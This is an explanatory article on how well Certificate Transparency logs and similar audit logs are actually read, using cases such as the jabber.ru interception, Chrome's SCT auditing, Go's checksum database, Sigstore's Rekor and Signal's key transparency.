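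ValdikSS confirmed 90 days of interception and thinks it may have lasted six months. During that time the interceptor could read any message without end-to-end encryption, download message history stored on the server, and act as any user who connected through the affected port. ValdikSS believes that the German authorities ordered the two hosting companies to set up the interception, and thinks it much less likely that someone broke into both companies' networks, but this is unconfirmed. Neither the companies nor Germany's domestic intelligence agency had commented when The Record published *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*.

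ValdikSS, who recommends Cert Spotter, says CT monitoring could have revealed the attack from the first day. An alert on 18 April would have come 94 days before the first confirmed interception, but apparently nobody at jabber.ru had subscribed to such alerts.

Only someone who knew how jabber.ru normally ordered its certificates could have recognized the rogue ones. The rogue certificates looked ordinary, unlike Fina's, which contained nonsense that any reader could see. Each genuine certificate covered one of the service's two domains and all its subdomains, while the rogue ones left out the subdomains or put both domains in a single certificate.

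Even with a subscription, the administrator would have had to read the alerts carefully. The rogue certificates came from Let's Encrypt, apparently the CA that jabber.ru already used, and servers renew such certificates automatically every few months. The administrator could easily have mistaken an alert about a rogue certificate for one about a renewal. But jabber.ru had only two genuine certificates, so checking every alert would have taken a few minutes a year.

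Cost may have discouraged some operators. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an essay written on the day of the disclosure, said Cert Spotter was too expensive for many volunteer services, although they could run its software themselves or search crt.sh by hand. In Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023), the operator of another XMPP service reports signing up for Cloudflare's alerts on all its important domains after the attack.

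As with Fina, the certificates did not have to be in the logs. Most chat programs do not check for SCTs, and some CAs will leave a certificate out of the logs if a customer asks. In *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, contributors thought that Let's Encrypt itself would find it hard to issue an unlogged certificate but that other CAs might not. A more careful interceptor could have got its certificates from one of those CAs.

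### Four ways to miss an entry

In both cases the log held the right entry and anyone could look it up. The reading failed in four different ways.

| Failure | Where it happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody subscribed to alerts | jabber.ru | A subscription, or a regular search of crt.sh |
| The monitor watched the wrong identifiers | Cloudflare, which had alerts for domain names but not for IP addresses | Alerts for everything a certificate can name |
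| Routine alerts drowned the unusual ones | Cloudflare and its customers | Automatic comparison with a list of what the owner ordered |
| The organisation mishandled a correct report | Cloudflare, twice | Screening staff who know what a misissued certificate is |

A monitor can also simply fail to return a certificate, as tests of the search services showed, but neither case depended on that.

Any one of these failures can be enough to keep a certificate unnoticed, and an organisation that fixes one may then face another. If jabber.ru had subscribed, it would still have had to tell rogue certificates from renewals. Cloudflare had a monitor, but it covered the wrong things and produced too much noise. When outsiders read the logs for Cloudflare, their first two reports went astray.

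Noise is probably the hardest of the four to fix permanently. An owner only has to subscribe or add a missing address once, but the number of routine alerts grows with every domain and renewal, and renewals will become more frequent as certificate lifetimes shrink. Cloudflare could filter its alerts because it had a complete record of its certificate orders. Many companies buy certificates through several departments and suppliers, so they would have to compile such a record first.

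An attack in October 2026 suggests that the list needs a fifth entry. Attackers broke into the registries that run the country endings .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). A registry's records determine which servers answer for a domain, and CAs rely on those servers when they check who controls it. *Gefälschte Google-Zertifikate* (Sakis, 2026) explains that the attackers obtained valid certificates by changing these records, without breaking into the domain owners' systems and without any error by the CAs. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* counts 32 such certificates in the logs, and The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) counts 12 for Google and YouTube domains.

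For these 32, somebody had read the logs and recognised the certificates. Chrome blocked the ones that Google, its maker, knew about. But people using other browsers remained exposed until the CAs revoked the certificates and those browsers recognised the revocations. Even when someone reads the logs correctly, the person who learns of the problem may be able to protect only some of the people at risk.

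Google also said that every domain under the three endings had been at risk. Sakis sensibly advises domain owners to search for their domains on crt.sh, but a shop owner in Ghana would first need to hear about the attack and know that crt.sh exists.

### What the logs were good for afterwards

The logs were very useful once somebody knew what to look for. Cloudflare had a list of nine Fina certificates 15 minutes after it declared an incident, and later extended the list to 12. It then searched the logs for certificates for all its other names and found no other unauthorised ones. It used Sectigo's crt.sh for the investigation because its own monitor had no convenient way to search. The jabber.ru investigators also used crt.sh to find their six certificates.

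Neither Fina nor the jabber.ru interceptor could remove anything from the CT logs without being caught. After the DigiNotar break-in, by comparison, Fox-IT could not be sure it had found every rogue certificate.

Outsiders could also check the CA's account. Fina's first report covered only 1.1.1.1. The journalist Christopher Kunz then found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and Fina confirmed that this was another test. On the mailing list where Zhang had reported the first three certificates, a participant named Wayne took what he called "a glance" through Censys and found Fina certificates for private network addresses and for domain names with spaces in them. Both kinds break industry rules. Zhang noted on 19 September that Fina had not yet revoked them.

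Fina's own checks were less thorough. Perincic admits that Fina's staff regularly examined a sample of customers' certificates but left out test certificates. Fina also had no working linter until it set one up in December 2025, three months after the incident.

However, a log records that a certificate exists, but does not show whether anybody used it. The jabber.ru investigators confirmed that the interceptor had used four of the six certificates, but were unsure about the other two. To work out when the interception took place, they needed the records of the outside scanning service, which covered Linode's network but not Hetzner's. Their estimate of how long it lasted therefore ranges from 90 days to six months, even though they knew to the second when each certificate became valid.

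Cloudflare's evidence was also incomplete. It checked the history of internet routing for signs that someone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1 and found none, but this check could not have detected an interception close to the user. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

The two searches also could not find certificates that nobody had logged. An empty result therefore proves less when the software at risk accepts such certificates. In April 2026 a hijacker took over the domain of eth.limo (2026), a service that lets ordinary browsers open websites with blockchain-based names. Its operators checked the CT logs afterwards and concluded that the hijacker had probably failed to get a valid certificate. That conclusion is reasonable for people whose browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The operators of jabber.ru could not have reassured their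 users in the same way, because most chat programs would have accepted an unlogged certificate.

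## Who checks that the certificate logs themselves are honest?

A search of the logs can find only what their operators have published. Browsers require SCTs, but an SCT is only an operator's promise to publish a certificate. Most browsers never check whether the operator kept that promise. Chrome is the only major browser known to do so, and it checks about one in 10,000 of the certificates it could. That is enough to expose a log that accidentally omits many certificates, but an attack on a few people would almost certainly go undetected.

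### Omission and split views

Suppose an attacker obtains a rogue certificate for example.com and gets two log operators to help hide it. The attacker needs two because Chrome requires SCTs from two different operators. The simplest method is for the operators to sign the SCTs but never add the certificate to their trees. A victim's browser finds two valid SCTs and connects, while the owner of example.com sees nothing unusual, even though their monitor reads every entry in both logs.

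Requesting an inclusion proof would expose the omission, because once the merge delay has passed, a cheating operator cannot supply the hashes that link the certificate to the log's root, as an honest one could. The SCT and the missing entry together are evidence against the operator. But the SCT is inside the rogue certificate, which only the attacker and the victims have seen. Treitz and co-author Robert Künnemann point out that a monitor has no reason to look for the entry if it does not know about the SCT.

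An operator can also show a split view, in which victims see a tree that contains the rogue certificate and monitors see one that does not. Even a browser that requested an inclusion proof would not detect this, because the proof would be valid for the tree it was shown. Each tree would also pass its own consistency checks, because entries are only added to it.

Someone has to compare the two trees to expose a split view. No consistency proof can connect a signed tree head from one with a later head from the other. Laurie and others write in a draft of CT's second version that such cheating "can be efficiently detected by comparing tree roots". The comparison is quick, but someone must first obtain a head from each tree, and the operator will try to prevent that.

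For now, a dishonest log operator has little need for a split view. Treitz and Künnemann found no browser that asks for inclusion proofs, so the operator can simply leave a certificate out of the log.

### Why browsers do not ask for the proof

To request an inclusion proof, a browser has to send the log the hash of the entry it wants to check. The operator holds the entries, so it can look up the hash and read the website's name. It also sees the user's internet address, so after a few months of requests it would have much of the user's browsing history. *SoK: SCT Auditing in Certificate Transparency* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues at Google, 2022) surveys the proposed solutions and finds important limitations in many of them. Several, for example, let a browser check privately for a missing certificate but not report one privately.

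Ayer described further obstacles in *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018). The logs could not handle a request from every browser for every connection. A new certificate may not be in the tree yet, so the browser would have to store it and ask the log about it later. A malicious website could then flood the browser with genuine certificates until the rogue one dropped out of storage. If the proof failed a day later, an error message about a misbehaving log would mean nothing to most users.

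Chrome's engineers planned to send the requests through the domain name system. Google's servers would have seen the address of the user's DNS server, which many people usually share, instead of the user's own. But the plan could have revealed visits to a company's internal websites. Eric Rescorla reports in Educated Guesswork that Chrome seems to have abandoned it.

Websites could instead supply the proof with the certificate, so the browser would not have to ask anyone for it. But this would bring back the delay that CAs had refused to accept when CT was designed. The proof would also have to lead to a recent tree head, and under one proposal servers would have needed a new proof every 14 days. Ayer knew of no server software that could fetch one automatically.

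### What became of gossip

CT's designers expected gossip between clients to expose split views, in which a log shows different contents to different clients. The 2013 specification states that "all clients should gossip with each other," exchanging at least their tree heads, but it leaves the method to a separate document. Rescorla calls this deferral "vigorous handwaving".

Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter worked on that document at the IETF. The January 2018 version of their draft ran to 57 pages and offered several routes:

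- **SCT feedback:** the browser returns SCTs to the website they belong to, and the website passes them to an auditor.
- **STH pollination:** browsers leave signed tree heads with the websites they visit, and auditors collect them there.
- **Trusted auditor:** the browser reports directly to an auditor that the user trusts.

SCT feedback protects privacy fairly well, because the website already knows that the user visited it. During an attack, however, the browser sends the SCTs to the attacker's machine instead of the real website. Under the draft, browsers would therefore send the same SCTs repeatedly, on the assumption that the interception would eventually end and the real site would then receive the evidence.

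The IETF abandoned the draft, and no browser is known to have implemented it. Browsers have no ordinary way to find one another, and home routers and firewalls block many direct connections between them. Tree heads can also reveal browsing habits. If a log signs a new head after every certificate, a browser that holds a particular head has probably visited the site whose certificate came just before it. The second version of CT, which browsers and logs never adopted, would have limited how often logs sign heads. A log that signed one head an hour would produce only 336 in two weeks, too few to reveal much about anyone.

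Gossip is more practical between parties that already communicate. Monitors can easily compare tree heads with one another. Apple uses gossip to protect the log of encryption keys for iMessage, where, as Rescorla notes, users' devices exchange messages anyway.

### How Chrome audits the logs

As a safeguard, Chrome initially required at least one SCT from a log run by Google. Google trusted itself not to hide certificates, but the rule made every CA dependent on Google.

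Chrome began SCT auditing in March 2021 with users who had agreed to share extra security data. That June, *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, the feature that warns users about dangerous sites. With auditing in place, Chrome dropped the Google-log rule in April 2022 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Two log operators can now hide a certificate without Google's help, so users depend more on the audits.

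The details come from the code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and from answers that Chrome's engineers gave to Lehmkuhl (2024), an MIT doctoral student, in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. For a user with default settings, an audit works as follows.

1. Chrome checks the certificate and its SCTs as usual. Only a certificate from a publicly trusted CA, with at least one valid SCT, can go forward to an audit.
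2. Chrome picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random. It selects about one in 10,000 for an audit.
3. It compares the selected SCT with a list of up to 1,024 popular ones that Google sends to every copy of Chrome. If the SCT is on the list, the audit ends there.
4. Otherwise Chrome waits until the log's merge delay has passed. It then allows at least one more hour for Google to copy the new entries, plus a random delay of up to an hour.
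5. It hashes the log entry and sends Google a short prefix of the hash. Google returns the rest of every hash it knows that starts with that prefix, and Chrome looks for a match on the user's own computer.
6. If it finds no match, it uploads the certificate, the SCT and the website's name to Google, which treats the case as a security incident. A copy of Chrome can send at most three such reports in its lifetime.

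For users who choose enhanced protection, Chrome skips the lookup and immediately uploads the full details of their sampled connections. DeBlasio explained this in 2023 in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, a mailing-list discussion that Jimmy Wang opened in 2022. Chrome doesn't audit any connections on Android, in Incognito windows or with Safe Browsing turned off.

Chrome's public design document gave the sampling rate as one in 1,000, but the code had one in 10,000. Chris Thompson of Chrome told Lehmkuhl in November 2024 that the figure in the code was correct and that Chrome had not overridden it.

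When Treitz and Künnemann compared five browsers in September 2026, Chrome was still the only one with confirmed auditing. They found no auditing in Firefox or Safari, and no information about Edge or Brave. Chromium's code now turns on the hash lookup by default, although they describe Chrome's auditing as opt-in, as it was in 2021.

The short prefix is supposed to hide which site the user visited, because many log entries share it. Lehmkuhl found this protection weaker than Chrome's engineers had calculated, because they had not accounted for a few sites getting most of the traffic. He cited a study in which more than 95% of page loads went to the million most popular domains. If that holds, Google could usually narrow a lookup to about two likely sites. DeBlasio acknowledged the oversight. He still considered the loss of privacy small, since lookups are rare and carry no account details,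 but he agreed that the weakness ruled out a higher sampling rate under the present scheme.

The whole process depends on Google, which keeps the copy of the logs, answers the lookups, receives the reports and decides what to do about them. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), the original design document, acknowledges that users have to trust Google to identify misbehaving logs. Chrome users already trust Google to write their browser, so this adds little risk for them. Users of other browsers benefit only indirectly, when Google finds a fault in a log that their browser also accepts.

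The default lookup would also miss an operator who showed Google a tree containing the rogue certificate and everyone else a tree without it. Chrome would find a match and send no report, and the domain owner's monitor would not find the certificate. Google would have to compare its tree heads with those of other monitors to discover the split.

### The odds of catching a hidden certificate

Let *p* be the chance that Chrome audits one use of a rogue certificate. The chance that this use escapes is 1 − *p*. If the attacker uses the certificate *n* times and each use has an independent chance of an audit, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one audit catches it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula that Treitz and Künnemann give. With Chrome's rate of one in 10,000, the results are:

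| Independent chances of an audit (*n*) | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Stark and Thompson explain that Chrome stores each sampling decision to avoid sending duplicate reports. If it does not select an SCT on the first visit, later visits add no new chance of selection until Chrome deletes that decision. A certificate with two SCTs therefore gives each copy of Chrome about two chances to check it, however often the user returns. An attacker who reads one person's email for a year runs almost no risk of being detected by auditing.

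Chrome's auditing is more likely to detect large attacks. The DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate reached about 300,000 users. If a tenth of them had used a browser that audited at Chrome's rate, the chance of detection would have been about 95%. But Chrome sends its audit reports to Google, and someone who could intercept a country's traffic to Google could also have blocked them. Chrome retries a failed report for about five days, and that attack lasted for weeks, so the blocking could have outlasted the retries.

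Stark and Thompson listed this problem themselves. They added that an attacker could watch a network to learn which users report to Google, and then avoid attacking them. They thought a determined or lucky attacker could probably always get around auditing, but that auditing would force the attacker to keep up the interception for longer and to study how Chrome works.

An attacker might also try to fake a match. In its published plan for the lookup, Chrome proposed comparing 12 bytes of each hash. Tom Ritter replied to DeBlasio that this was enough to prevent accidental matches, but that an attacker could keep generating SCTs to find one that matched an entry already in the log. DeBlasio expected Chrome to use a longer hash.

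In 2024, DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for finding unintended faults. He said Chrome would have to raise the sampling rate by several orders of magnitude to detect targeted attacks effectively.

Lehmkuhl suggested auditing connections to less popular sites at a higher rate, since these sites get few audits because few people load them. If Chrome kept its present rate for the sites that receive 95% of traffic and audited one in 2,500 connections to the rest, the less popular sites would get four times as many audits. The average rate would rise only to about one in 8,700, and costs would rise by about 15%.

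A much higher rate would need better privacy. Private information retrieval, a family of methods for searching a database without revealing the query to the database's owner, could provide it. Heimberger's October 2024 slides, *SCT Auditing*, compared schemes that needed between 37 kilobytes and 3 megabytes per query. A browser could combine a day's lookups into one query, which would make this practical for many users.

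### A formal test of auditing and gossip

Treitz and Künnemann tested how much each safeguard adds in principle. They modeled CT in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds an attack that breaks it. Attackers in the model can read, block and forge network messages and take over CAs, logs and monitors, but they cannot break the cryptography.

They tested for accountability, which means that if a browser accepts a certificate containing false information, the evidence should identify everyone responsible and no one else. They started with CAs alone and then added logs, monitors, auditing and gossip in turn.

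| System | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify a guilty CA | Does the evidence identify a cheating log? |
|---|---|---|
| CT alone | The logs and the monitor | No |
| CT with gossip | The logs and the monitor | Yes |
| CT with auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| CT with auditing and signed receipts | None of the CAs, logs or monitors | Yes |

With Certificate Transparency alone, a dishonest log can hide a misissued certificate from the monitor, which then has no evidence against anyone. Auditing solves this because the browser hands over the certificate and its signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). The certificate authority signed the certificate and a log signed each SCT, so the monitor can identify both the authority and the log responsible.

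Gossip does no better than CT alone at identifying CAs that misissue certificates, because a tree head is only a signed summary of the log. Suppose a log shows a browser one tree and the monitor another. When the monitor receives the browser's tree head, it can prove that the log presented two different trees. But it still does not have the hidden certificate, so it cannot tell whether a CA misissued anything. The log might have hidden a properly issued certificate.

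The result for auditing applies only to the certificates that a browser audits, and Chrome audits very few. It also assumes that the monitor knows which certificates the domain's owner ordered. Google knows this for its own domains but not for most others, so after finding a hidden certificate it would usually have to ask the owner.

The monitor must also act on what it receives. The model includes monitors that "sleep", which means they receive a rogue certificate and do nothing. Nobody can later tell such a monitor from one that never received the certificate. Treitz and Künnemann tried adding a signed receipt that the monitor would give the browser for each report. If the domain's owner later discovered the attack, the receipt would prove that the monitor had received the report. They describe this as a demonstration, not a finished proposal, and no browser uses it.

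For connections that no browser audits, users still have to trust the logs. The browsers in the comparison accept logs from seven or eight operators, and an attacker needs help from any two of them, so users are safe only if at most one operator is willing to cheat. The browsers also accept nearly the same logs. Since few CAs would use a log that Chrome rejects, Google in effect chooses the trusted logs for everyone.

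### Is CT just a second signature?

Rescorla, who also edited the current standard for encrypted web connections, went further in December 2023, arguing in Educated Guesswork that CT works in practice as a countersigning scheme. A CA signs the certificate, two logs add signatures to show that they have seen it, and the browser trusts all three. The browser never uses the Merkle tree. In his view, the logs could replace the tree with a plain list of certificates and users would be just as secure.

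The tree also makes logs fragile. An operator that loses a few certificates in a queue, or is down for more than a day, breaks its promises and may be removed from the browsers' lists. Rescorla accepted that the tree might be useful one day if somebody found a way to check proofs privately, but he thought it was a burdensome way to prepare for that.

Rescorla had written that CT had "more or less given up on public verifiability". Emily Stark of Chrome replied that he had overlooked Chrome's auditing, and he softened the claim to say that CT provides a fairly limited amount. Ryan Hurst, who used to work on security at Google, argued that Chrome's rules for logs were mainly meant to keep the whole system healthy rather than to find operators to trust, and that auditing had allowed Chrome to relax those rules. Rescorla partly agreed, but said that the arrangement makes Google the guarantor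 that log operators have published their certificates.

The later evidence supports Rescorla on targeted attacks, since DeBlasio conceded that auditing does little against them, and Stark on accidents, since auditing has caught real ones. Rescorla's case is weakest for monitors, because they do use the tree, and it lets them prove that an operator has altered or removed an old entry. Without that ability, the investigators of the jabber.ru interception would have had less reason to believe that the six certificates they found were still the ones the log had first recorded.

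Rescorla still saw some value in CT. Most CA failures are mistakes that nobody tries to hide, and publication exposes those whether or not browsers can verify that it happened. A CA that wants to hide a certificate now has to recruit two log operators, which is much harder than acting alone.

### The faults that have come to light

The known log failures look like accidents. In August 2023 DigiCert had to retire a log because a single bit had flipped in one of its entries. Once an operator has signed a root that covers a faulty entry, it cannot correct the entry without contradicting its own signature. In November 2023 an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of its log past the deadline for adding them. Rescorla, who lists both cases, adds that Google has also missed the deadline at least once.

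Thompson told Lehmkuhl that Chrome's auditing had detected SCTs for certificates missing from the logs. The most recent case at the time was Sabre 2025h1, a log run by Sectigo that had missed its deadline. A fault like this can affect thousands of certificates and very many users, so even a tiny sample is likely to include some of them.

Other checks can catch faults that inclusion and consistency proofs miss. For example, SSLMate's Cert Spotter found the DigiCert logs that accepted certificates outside the logs' published dates in 2025. Those logs had included the certificates they promised to include and had not rewritten any entries, so neither proof would have revealed the mistake.

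Neither Rescorla's list nor the Chrome engineers' account includes a malicious split view, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. An accidental log failure affects everyone, so monitors notice it. A cheating operator would target as few people as possible with its second tree, and their browsers would not request the tree.

### Witnesses

Witnesses are a more practical way to prevent split views than gossip between browsers. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the log's operator produces a new head, it sends the witness a consistency proof. If the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one, the witness signs the new head. Software that relies on the log accepts only heads with enough witness signatures and does not have to contact any other user.

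A witness has little work to do, because the proofs are short and it does not need to download or interpret the entries. It would therefore sign the head of a log even if the log were full of rogue certificates.

The number of signatures required determines how many dishonest witnesses an operator needs to present a split view. Suppose a log has ten witnesses and software accepts any head with five signatures. A cheating operator could show one tree to five witnesses and another to the other five, and both heads would have enough signatures even if all ten witnesses were honest. If software required seven signatures, the operator would need at least four dishonest witnesses to sign both heads, while the six honest ones split three and three. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, a split view needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

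However, witnesses cannot detect an omission. If an operator signs an SCT but leaves the certificate out of the log, the tree is still consistent, so every honest witness will sign its head. Witnesses also would not protect people who use today's browsers, because browsers check SCTs, which do not refer to any tree head. The browser rules that Treitz and Künnemann compared in 2026 set a minimum number of SCTs, and the comparison includes no requirement for witness signatures.

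Browsers could benefit from witnesses if certificates came with inclusion proofs instead of SCTs. Merkle Tree Certificates, a proposed replacement for today's certificates, would work this way. A log operator could no longer omit a certificate, because browsers would reject it without a proof, and witnesses could vouch that everyone sees the same tree. Sites would still have to wait for the log, so a site that needed a certificate at once would have to use an ordinary one with SCTs. In the abstract for the talk *SCT Auditing Revisited* (Transparency.dev, 2024), Heimberger estimated that fewer than 0.1% of connections would then need an audit. Browsers could check nearly all of those, but an attacker would have a strong reason to make sure a rogue certificate was an ordinary one.

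## Are other audit logs read any better?

Only some other audit logs are read better. Signal's messaging app now automatically checks its user's entries in a public log. Public logs of software releases have few known readers, and scanners detected two of the attacks described below by examining the software itself. Most audit logs are private. In 2025, the organisations that called in one large security firm had discovered only about half of their break-ins themselves.

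### Go's checksum database

Programmers who use Google's Go language build programs largely from modules, which are packages of code that other people have published. Google runs a public append-only log, the checksum database, which holds a hash of each module version. Valsorda explains that the database stores the hash when someone first uses a version and gives everyone the same hash from then on. The go command, which downloads modules, stops if a download does not match that hash. This check detects changes to the code of an existing version, including altered code sent to only one victim, without anyone having to read the log.

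The comparison cannot show whether a new version is legitimate. If an attacker takes over an author's account and publishes version 1.5, every download of it will match the log. As with certificates, only the owner knows which entries to expect.

Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitor Cert Spotter, has audited the database since 2020 with a similar program called Source Spotter. It checks that the database gives everyone consistent information and never lists two hashes for one version. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes an added check on the Go toolchain, the compiler and related programs, which the go command can download and run automatically. Anyone who builds a recent toolchain from its source code should get an identical file. Source Spotter builds each one and compares its hash with the one in the log. By late October 2025 it had built all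 2,672 toolchains since Go 1.21.0, and every hash matched.

This is good evidence that nobody added a backdoor to the finished programs, but the test would not catch a backdoor in the source code. Google could also have sent source code with a matching backdoor only to Source Spotter, so Ayer publishes hashes of the source he used for others to compare. Google runs the same test on its own builds, but that does not reassure anyone who suspects Google. Ayer took on the job because, he wrote, the safeguards "mean nothing if no one is checking".

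### Alerts for unexpected releases only

Authors can subscribe to a free Source Spotter feed that lists new versions of their modules. "Approximately 100%" of the database's entries are legitimate, Ayer writes in *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026), so an author who gets an alert for every release will probably overlook the one that matters. He first thought of comparing the log with the author's online code repository. That seemed complicated, and it would have missed an attacker who had taken over the company hosting the repository. Instead, the author now approves each release:

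1. The author installs a small tool and creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the author's computer.
2. The author subscribes to a feed whose address contains a hash of the public key.
3. For each new release, the tool computes the module's hashes from the author's own copy of the code and signs them.
4. The tool uploads the signed hashes, and Source Spotter verifies the signature.
5. Source Spotter leaves that version out of the author's feed.

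If the author approves every release, the feed stays empty until a version appears that the author did not make. Cloudflare similarly cut the noise in its certificate alerts, but it could build its list of expected certificates automatically because it orders them itself. A Go author has to remember to approve each release, or use Ayer's short script, which labels and approves a release in one step. Anyone who stole the author's signing key could approve a malicious version and keep it out of the feed.

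The go command does not move a program to a newer version just because one exists, so an author who responds quickly to an alert can act before most users have installed the malicious version.

### A backdoor that lasted three years

In November 2021 somebody published a copy of BoltDB, a widely used database module, under the name boltdb-go instead of boltdb. The copy contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on any machine that used it. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reports that Google's module mirror, the server from which the go command normally downloads modules, stored the malicious version. To hide the backdoor, the attacker then changed a label on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the same version number pointed to clean code. People who inspected the code on GitHub therefore found nothing wrong, even though installing the module still gave users the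 backdoor.

The module went unnoticed for more than three years, until an AI scanner at Boychenko's company, Socket, flagged it. The Go vulnerability database's *GO-2025-3451* (2025) listed it as malicious the day after Socket published its findings.

The log had worked as designed, since the mirror served the copy that was first recorded. Alerts to BoltDB's real developers would not have helped, because the entry was under a different name that only the attacker would have followed. A reader could have found the module by searching for names that imitate popular ones, as some certificate monitors do. Comparing the logged hash with the code on GitHub would also have exposed the swap, but programmers who download through the mirror never do this.

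In August 2026 Go's maintainers disclosed two flaws that an attacker could have exploited without any reader of the log being able to detect it. According to OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), a malicious download server could forge parts of the hash tree to make the go command accept code that did not match the log. The other flaw, described in OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026), let a malicious database and download server together supply code that was not in the log. The maintainers have fixed both, and programmers can check whether either affected them by deleting their saved hashes and downloading the modules again.

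### Rekor, a log of software signatures

Sigstore is a service for signing software. When a project's automated release system signs a package, Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the project and the build process. PyPI and npm, the main package registries for Python and JavaScript, support these signatures.

A maintainer who watches Rekor can find out that somebody has signed a package in the project's name. But the monitoring program was still not ready for production use in December 2025, according to *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) by Trail of Bits, a security firm that was improving the program with funding from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maintainers had to run the program themselves, and a hosted service that would send them alerts was only an idea. Red Hat leaves the monitor off by default in its signing product. Nobody seems to have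 published how many projects use the monitor.

An attack in May 2026 suggests how hard a monitor's job would be. The target was TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages that programmers download millions of times a week. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, describes three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a misconfigured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges.
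2. This code planted malicious files in a store that TanStack's release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, it loaded the files. They read the project's login token from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

The attacker published 84 malicious package files this way, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other companies. All 84 files had valid signatures that named the right project and build process, so a program that checked for the expected signer would have accepted them. A maintainer watching Rekor would have received accurate alerts that looked like those for any other release, and would have had to know that no release was due to notice the problem.

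InfoQ (2026) reports that outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, credits the company's AI package analyser with the detection. Such an analyser had an advantage over a signature monitor because the packages contained malware but their signatures were valid.

SLSA proposes a simple alert for any package published during a failed run, which could also have caught the attack. Both release runs that published malicious packages had failed because one of TanStack's own tests detected a problem. The alert would have gone off within minutes, and SLSA estimates that it could have cut the exposure by hours. That estimate is hard to reconcile with InfoQ's 20 minutes unless SLSA is counting the time until the packages were removed. SLSA concedes that an attacker with full control of the build could avoid the alert.

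### Key transparency in messaging apps

Signal, WhatsApp and Messenger encrypt messages so only the sender and recipient can read them. But the sender's app gets the recipient's public key from the service, and a compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead. Signal users have long been able to rule this out by comparing a "safety number" with each contact, in person or over another channel. Almost nobody did, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*.

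Key transparency records users' keys in an append-only log that apps and outside auditors can check. Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's log. Meta (2025) announced key transparency for Messenger, and Signal introduced its version in August 2026.

In Signal's version, the user's own app does most of the reading. It regularly looks up the user's phone number and username and checks the keys recorded for them. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) explains how Signal reduced the work enough for a phone to do it. Unlike a certificate log, Signal's log has a sorted index for every point in its history, so the app does not have to read every entry.

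Suppose Alice's key appears once in a log of a billion entries, and Bob wants to find it. Bob's app starts at the middle of the log and checks the index as it stood at that point. If Alice is already in the index, her entry is in the first half of the log; otherwise it is in the second. Each step halves the range, so the app needs about 30 steps at most. Alice's app follows the same steps, so it checks the same entries that Bob's app relies on.

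This works only if Alice and Bob see the same log. Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits each run an auditor, and Trail of Bits is not paid for the work (Trail of Bits, 2026). Each auditor keeps its own copy of the tree and signs only one version of its history. The app requires endorsements from all three within the past seven days, so unless all three cheated, a malicious server could show Alice and Bob different logs for at most a week before apps started to show warnings.

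The auditors see only scrambled identifiers and cannot tell whether a key is Alice's. Her app can check the key against its record of which keys belong to her devices, so Alice does not have to remember anything. None of the other logs has such a clear definition of an unexpected entry.

The warning is much less clear. When an app finds an unfamiliar key, it displays a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", which can also appear for harmless reasons. Bob has to start the check on Alice's key by hand, and he needs her phone number to do it. Most key changes are legitimate, so if her key has changed, he still has to ask her about it. The system also cannot detect someone who has taken over Alice's whole account.

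None of these services seems to have reported catching a false key, though Signal's check is too new for the lack of reports to mean much. It is also unclear how many users have the feature running, since Trail of Bits explains how to turn it on and Yen explains how to turn it off.

### Break-ins that the victims did not find

Companies keep far more logs in private than in public, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone reads the private ones. The best available figures come from investigations after break-ins. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, covers targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025.

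| How the organisation first learned of the break-in | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found evidence itself | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| Another organisation told it | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told it | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Nearly half of the victims still learned of the break-in from somebody else, despite a clear improvement. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was nine days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider did. Part of that difference may be because skilled intruders are harder for anyone to find. The median was 122 days in espionage cases and in cases where North Koreans had obtained remote IT jobs.

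People reading logs probably discover less than 52% of intrusions. Mandiant cannot count intrusions that nobody has discovered, and the 52% may include alarms from security software.

Some intruders stay in a system for longer than its logs are kept. Break-ins that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, while Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. The record of how the intruder got in was often gone by the time anyone looked. The EU AI Act's general minimum of six months would also have been too short.

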